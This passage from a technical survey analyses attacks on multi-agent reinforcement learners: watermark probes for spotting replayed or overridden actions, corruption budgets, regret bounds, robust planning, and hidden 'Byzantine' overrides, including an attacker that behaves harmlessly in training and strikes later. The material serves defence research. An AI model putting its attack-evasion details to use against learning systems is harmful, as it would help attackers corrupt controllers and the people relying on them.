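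*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extends watermarking to camera images. A simulated robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm, and the attacker replaces the live images with recorded ones. A neural network predicts how a compressed version of the image should change after each watermarked action. With the watermark, the detector caught 29 of 30 attacks after they began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining run, it raised a false alarm before the attack began. It also raised false alarms in 6 of 30 runs without an attack. Without the watermark, it raised no alarms.

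Using detection to trigger an automatic stop also made the robot safer. In a separate test under attack, the robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 runs without the stop and in none with it.

A stronger watermark is easier to detect but disturbs the robot's movements more. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the strength during operation, and Parameshwaran and colleagues do the same.

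Both watermarking schemes assume that the attacker cannot see the probe. Satchidanandan and Kumar also assume a secure network and known dynamics. The channel attacker violates the secrecy assumption because it reads every action after the agent has added the probe.

Secrecy matters less when the attacker cannot falsify states, because the attacker can then produce the correct response to a probe only by letting the environment execute it. But probes must still look like ordinary choices, or the attacker could let them through and override the rest. An agent that explores at random already makes suitable probes. It can compare its log of choices with the states that follow, if it knows which states to expect.

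An attacker who overrides every agent's actions could still evade a detector that watches only the states. *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Dey and Chatterjee, 2023) studies attacks that hijack actions but leave the sensor readings intact. Under a technical condition, an observer with an infinitely long record of states can tell with certainty whether an attack took place if and only if the record's likelihood under normal operation, divided by its likelihood under attack, tends to zero in attacked runs. The paper excludes attackers who control every action and know the whole system, because they could remain undetected forever.

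The channel attacker can override every agent's actions, but the agents have a log of the actions they chose. If the attacker replaced each choice with a new random draw from the same policy, the sequence of states would look normal but would not match the log.

Probes do not expose false rewards, because the attacker can see the probe and then set the reward to any value. To detect false rewards, the agents need a measurement that the attacker cannot alter, such as each robot's own count of the cans in its basket.

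## What can agents that expect manipulation still guarantee?

An agent that cannot tell whether it is under attack can still choose a policy that limits the harm an attack would do. Liu and Lai leave defence to future work, so the guarantees below come from studies of other attackers, and each needs testing against the mixed attack.

With no assumption about the attacker, a learner can guarantee very little. In the earlier example, every reward is 0 or 1, and the average reward is 0.8 for action A and 0.3 for B. If the attacker changes three in four of A's ones to zeros, A's average reward appears to be 0.2. The learner would see the same data in a game without an attacker where A's true average is 0.2. If it chooses A in a fraction $q$ of rounds, it loses $0.1q$ per round in the game without an attacker. In the attacked game it loses $0.5(1-q)$ per round, measured by the rewards the environment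 issues.

The larger of these losses is smallest at $q = 5/6$, where both are about 0.083. A learner that uses this $q$ to limit its losses in both games therefore loses about 83,000 over a million rounds, even if nobody attacks it. A learner with sublinear regret in the honest game almost always chooses B, so it loses nearly 0.5 per round in the attacked game.

To do better, the learner has to assume some limit on the attacker. The limit may apply to the total amount of manipulation, to the changes the attacker can make at each step, or to the agents it controls.

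### A limited corruption budget

Suppose the learner knows that the attacker can change its rewards by at most $C = 1{,}000$ in total. After $n$ choices of A, the attacker can have lowered the average by at most $1{,}000/n$. Leaving random noise aside, the learner should give up on A only when

$$0.2 + \frac{1{,}000}{n} < 0.3,$$

which takes 10,000 choices. In the honest game, each of those choices loses 0.1, so the learner's caution costs it 1,000, the same as $C$. A gap half as large would take twice as many choices at half the loss each, so the total would still be $C$.

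In the attacked game, each choice of A uses 0.6 of the attacker's budget on average. The budget runs out after about 1,700 choices, and the learner then starts to see A's real rewards. But an attacker with a budget of 6,000 could keep corrupting A's rewards for all 10,000 choices. The learner would then give up on A, and the attacker would need no more of its budget.

Rangi and colleagues cite a bound for BARBAR-RL, a single-agent learner that Chen and colleagues published in 2021. If the attacker can see the learner's actions, the regret over $T$ episodes is of order

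$$\sqrt{T} + C^2.$$

Here $C$ counts corruption of both rewards and transition probabilities. An override changes which reward and transition probabilities apply, so the bound covers overrides too. Ignoring constants, a total corruption of 100 over a million one-step episodes raises the regret from 1,000 to 11,000. A total of 1,000 raises it to about a million, the most the learner could lose.

Rangi and colleagues use this bound to show that no attack that works on every standard learner can have a much lower cost than the mixed attack. If an attack's cost grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, then $C^2$ grows more slowly than $T$, and BARBAR-RL's regret remains sublinear. The attack therefore cannot make BARBAR-RL follow, in almost every episode, a target policy that is worse than the best policy by a fixed amount. Without an attack, BARBAR-RL has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, so it is one of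 the learners that the mixed attack is meant to defeat. An attack that defeats all of these learners must have a cost of at least order $\sqrt{T}$, which the mixed attack matches up to logarithmic factors.

An attacker facing one particular learner may pay less. Against UCB-H, for example, the LCB-H attack described earlier costs only a logarithmic amount.

The success of the mixed attack also implies that such learners cannot avoid regret that grows with $C^2$. If the target policy is worse than the best one by a fixed amount, a learner that has been taught to follow it has a true regret of order $T$, the square of the attacker's total corruption. The learner in the example avoided this quadratic growth only because it knew $C$ and accepted a regret of $C$ even when nobody attacked.

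A budget therefore gives limited protection. An efficient attack may need total manipulation on the order of $T^{3/4}$, whose square grows faster than $T$. BARBAR-RL's bound also assumes a single learner in a fixed environment. When several agents learn together, each agent's policy changes alter the environment for the others. These changes may use up the budget before any attack begins.

### Budgets when several agents are learning

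Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, study one-step games that the same players repeat for $T$ rounds. In each round, an algorithm suggests a mixed strategy to each player, meaning a probability for each action. The player may end up using a different one, and the payoffs it observes may be wrong. Two totals measure the corruption for player $i$:

$$\hat{C}_i \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| x_i^t - \hat{x}_i^t \right\|_1, \qquad \tilde{C}_i \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| u_i^t - \tilde{u}_i^t \right\|_\infty.$$

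The first is the sum of the differences between the suggested strategy $\hat{x}_i^t$ and the strategy the player used, $x_i^t$. Forcing a player to take a particular action adds at most 2 to this sum. The second is the sum of the largest error in each round's observed payoffs $\tilde{u}_i^t$, relative to the true payoffs $u_i^t$.

The algorithm favours actions that have done well so far, and it counts the latest round twice, using it as a forecast of the next round. If every agent uses the algorithm, strategies change slowly and the forecasts are accurate. When the observed payoffs fluctuate, the algorithm adjusts its strategy in smaller steps. It does not need to know the corruption totals.

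In a two-player game with opposed payoffs and $m$ actions each, if only strategies are corrupted, player $x$ has a regret of at most about

$$\sqrt{\left(\log m + \hat{C}_x + \hat{C}_y\right)\log m} + \hat{C}_x,$$

ignoring constants. Without corruption, this doesn't grow with the number of rounds at all. If the opponent's departures total 10,000, they add only about 100 to player $x$'s regret, apart from constants and logarithms. The same amount of interference with player $x$'s own strategy adds about 10,000.

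No algorithm can remove this larger penalty. Tsuchiya and colleagues prove this with a game in which one of player $x$'s actions yields a reward of 0 and all the others yield 1. The player loses 1 each time an attacker forces it to take the bad action, whatever it has learned. They also prove that, for some games, an opponent's departures must leave at least one player with regret of order $\sqrt{\hat{C}_y}$.

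With more than two players, they bound swap regret, which is what a player could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another of its choice. Low swap regret for everyone leads to a correlated equilibrium. Ignoring the numbers of players and actions, player $i$'s swap regret is of order

$$\log T + \sqrt{\hat{S}\log T} + \hat{C}_i,$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the sum of all the players' departures. Again, a player's own departures count in full and those of others only through a square root. Errors in the observed payoffs add a term proportional to $\tilde{C}_i$ if regret is measured by the true payoffs.

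*Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) gives algorithms that work without being told the range of the payoffs. With two players, the guarantee still depends on the square root of an opponent's departures, but the new algorithm for more players has no such guarantee. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (Zhou, Dong and Wang, 2025) shows that players using similar algorithms converge to the set of Nash equilibria in several classes of games where their interests conflict. They still converge if they depart from the algorithm, as long as the total of their departures stays finite however long play continues. The total manipulation in the mixed attack can grow without limit, so this result offers no protection against it.

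These rates are much better than $\sqrt{T} + C^2$ because the players get much more information. After each round, a player observes what each of its actions would have earned on average. In the cooperate/defect game, cooperating earns at least 0.4 more than defecting. To hide this, an attacker would have to falsify the payoffs in every round, including those in which the player defects. Even if it lowered one payoff and raised the other, each would have to change by about 0.2, for a total of about 200,000 per player over a million rounds. The rates for games do not apply to an agent on the channel, which sees only the reward for the action it chose. The mixed attacker therefore has to intervene only when such an agent tries something other than the target.

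### Learning from partly corrupted records

*Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies learning from recorded data. The attacker's budget is a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records, which it can replace with anything, including false states and actions. The learner tries to find a Nash equilibrium of the real game. Its error is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating from the policies it finds.

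The method works backwards from the last step, as in earlier sections, but estimates the Q-values with a form of regression that tolerates outliers. It also makes each player's estimates deliberately pessimistic where the data are thin. In a linear Markov game with $d$ features, $H$ steps and $K$ recorded episodes, the error depends on how well the data cover the game:

| What the data cover | Error due to corruption | Can the attacker change states and actions? |
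|---|---|---|
| All features, even after corruption | $H^2 d\epsilon$ | Yes |
| The equilibrium and one-player deviations from it, even after corruption | $H^2 d\epsilon$ | No |
| The equilibrium and one-player deviations from it, before corruption only | $H^2 d^{3/2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | Yes |

The errors in the table are orders of magnitude, up to logarithmic factors. A further term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, but the errors in the table don't shrink with more data if the attacker corrupts the same share of it. No method can bring the error below the order of $Hd\epsilon$. The square root in the last row matters when $\epsilon$ is small, because 1% corruption enters the bound as 10%.

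The data must cover one-player deviations because the learner cannot otherwise tell whether a player would gain by deviating. Nika and colleagues point out that if the data do not cover all the features, the learner must also know $\epsilon$ to converge to an equilibrium.

The earlier attack that fakes an equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors far exceeds this budget. It changes two of five records, so $\epsilon$ is 40%. With one feature for each of the nine action pairs, $Hd\epsilon$ is 3.6, while the error in that game can be at most 2.

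### Planning against the worst attacker

A defender can assume that the attacker will do its worst at every step, within known limits, instead of limiting the total. McMahan and colleagues first consider the attacker's problem. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces its own Markov decision process, which splits each step of the real environment into four smaller ones, one for each thing the attacker might change.

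The attacker needs to remember only what has happened since the current step began. If rewards take finitely many values, adding this memory to the original process makes it only polynomially larger, so standard planning methods find the best attack efficiently. An attacker that knows neither the environment nor the victim's policy can learn the best attack by trial and error.

The defender and attacker play a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a policy first and the attacker then responds as well as it can. A policy that resists one known attack is not enough, because other attackers will use other methods, and an attacker could lie about its method to lure the defender into a policy that suits the attacker.

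Against a hostile attacker that can only override actions, the defender can compute the best guarantee backwards from the last step:

$$V_h(s) = \max_{\mathbf{a}} \min_{\tilde{\mathbf{a}} \in \mathcal{B}(s,\mathbf{a})} \left[ R_h(s,\tilde{\mathbf{a}}) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_h(\cdot \mid s,\tilde{\mathbf{a}})} V_{h+1}(s') \right].$$

The set $\mathcal{B}(s,\mathbf{a})$ consists of the joint actions that the attacker can make the environment execute when the agents choose $\mathbf{a}$. Randomising doesn't help the defender, because the attacker sees the chosen action before it responds.

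The three-state game shows how this works if the two agents plan as a team and the attacker can override only agent 2. At the second step, agent 1 guarantees 0.5 by cooperating in either state. Defecting guarantees only 0.1 in $s_2$ and does no better than cooperating in $s_3$. In $s_1$, cooperating guarantees 0.5 plus the 0.5 from the second step. If agent 1 defects there, the attacker can make agent 2 defect too, and the team gets 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Agent 1 should therefore always cooperate, which guarantees the team a total of 1, compared with the 2 it could earn without an attacker.

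In the lava grid described earlier, the best defence still earns the full reward of 3. The defender knows which two regions are unguarded, and the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues finds a path between them.

If the attacker can falsify observations, the defender has to act without knowing the state, and finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard. If the agents receive true states, as they do in the channel model, a defender that knows the game can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. This method treats several agents as one agent that chooses a joint action, so the agents have to plan together, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

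For a learner on the channel, the assumptions are a bigger problem than the computation. The defender must know which changes the attacker can make. If the attacker can override every agent in every state, $\mathcal{B}(s,\mathbf{a})$ contains every joint action whatever the agents choose, so all policies have the same guarantee. In the cooperate/defect game, that guarantee is 0.1, the reward for joint defection. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may not help against an attacker that is too powerful, and they recommend better detection to restrict what the attacker can do.

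Corrupted rewards can mislead a defender that is still learning the game, but not one that already knows it and so has no need to learn from the rewards it receives. McMahan and colleagues show that a defender can learn a defence against a hostile attacker from a polynomial number of samples, but it learns to maximise the reward it receives, after any corruption.

Action-robust training aims at similar protection through practice instead of exact planning. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, list several versions for cooperative teams. Some train a team while its members change, and others train it against a population of simulated attackers. These methods need an explicit model of the attack to train against, and the resulting protection can be narrow. After Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against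 one adversary, a new adversary tripped it.

### Hidden overrides without a budget

In Sun and Wang's own model, the attacker controls the same agents in every episode, but the team does not know which ones. A central planner chooses a joint action, and the attacker sees it before replacing the compromised agents' parts. The planner observes the states and the true rewards, but not the executed actions. The name "Byzantine" comes from a classic problem in distributed computing, in which some participants appear to work normally while sabotaging the rest.

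The attacker may interfere at every step. A learner that tolerates a limited amount of corruption therefore gets no useful guarantee here.

How much a team can guarantee depends on what the attacker sees before it acts. Suppose agent 1 is honest, agent 2 is compromised, and the team gets 1 if their two actions differ and 0 if they match. An attacker that sees agent 1's choice can always match it, so the team can guarantee only 0. If the attacker has to act without seeing the choice, agent 1 can toss a coin and guarantee an average of 0.5. The channel attacker sees every action, so the first case applies.

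Let $W(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ guarantees against the worst overrides, and let $v^*$ be the highest such guarantee. The security regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[v^* - W(\pi^k)\right].$$

It measures how exposed the team's policies were, whether or not the attacker took advantage. If $m_k$ is the reward the team could expect in episode $k$ under the overrides that the attacker was actually using, the security regret splits into two parts:

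$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[v^* - m_k\right] + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[m_k - W(\pi^k)\right].$$

The first part is the return regret, which compares what the team earned with the best guarantee. The second is the response gap, which measures how far the attacker held back. This gap is never negative, and it is zero if the attacker always did its worst.

Two one-step games show why the response gap matters. The attacker controls agent 2, and the planner may even know this. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the rewards are as follows:

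| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 executes 0, either game | Agent 2 executes 1, game X | Agent 2 executes 1, game Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the attacker always makes agent 2 execute 0, the team gets 1 in every episode of either game, so the data are identical and the planner cannot tell which game it is in. The safe action for agent 1 is 0 in game X and 1 in game Y. Each action agent 1 takes is therefore safe in one game and exposed in the other. The security regrets in the two games add up to $K$, so the expected security regret is at least $K/2$ in at least one of them. Over a million episodes, that is at least 500,000, even though the team never lost any reward. An attacker could behave harmlessly throughout training and attack later, when the team relies on a policy that it has never seen fail.

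Sun and Wang give a learning algorithm whose expected security regret is at most of order

$$H^2 S\sqrt{AK}$$

plus the expected response gap, up to logarithmic factors. $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. The algorithm does not try to work out who is compromised or what the overrides were. It considers simple hypotheses, each of which recommends one action per state and puts a lower limit on the average reward and future value that follow. It keeps the hypotheses that still fit the data and uses them to choose the next policy. An earlier method by Appel and Kosoy leads to a bound larger by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$.

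The return regret satisfies the same bound without the response gap, whatever the attacker does. The team's average reward per episode therefore eventually comes close to $v^*$ or exceeds it, even though the team never learns which of its members to distrust. This may be the more useful result for an owner who cares about the rewards collected so far. A guarantee has to include the response gap only if it covers what the attacker could still do.

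The bound's constants are so large that in the three-state game, which has two steps and four joint actions, it rules nothing out until about 230 million episodes. The algorithm also has to solve a difficult optimisation problem before each episode. Sun and Wang assume that this problem can be solved almost exactly, but do not show how to do so in polynomial time.

This guarantee holds trivially when the attacker has full control of the channel. If every agent is compromised, the planner's choices don't affect which actions the environment executes, so every policy guarantees the same amount and the security regret is zero. In the cooperate/defect game, $v^*$ would be 0.1. A team that the mixed attack had taught to defect would have zero security regret, yet it would get only a tenth of the reward it could get without an attacker.

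False rewards break the guarantee even when the attacker controls only some of the agents. Suppose the attacker controls only agent 2 in the cooperate/defect game but can also corrupt rewards. The planner can guarantee a true reward of 0.5 by having agent 1 cooperate. But the attacker could make agent 2 always defect and deliver a reward of 0 whenever agent 1 cooperates. The team would then appear to earn 0.1 when agent 1 defects and 0 when it cooperates. A planner that took these rewards as true would learn to have agent 1 defect, and the team would earn 0.1 instead of 0.5.
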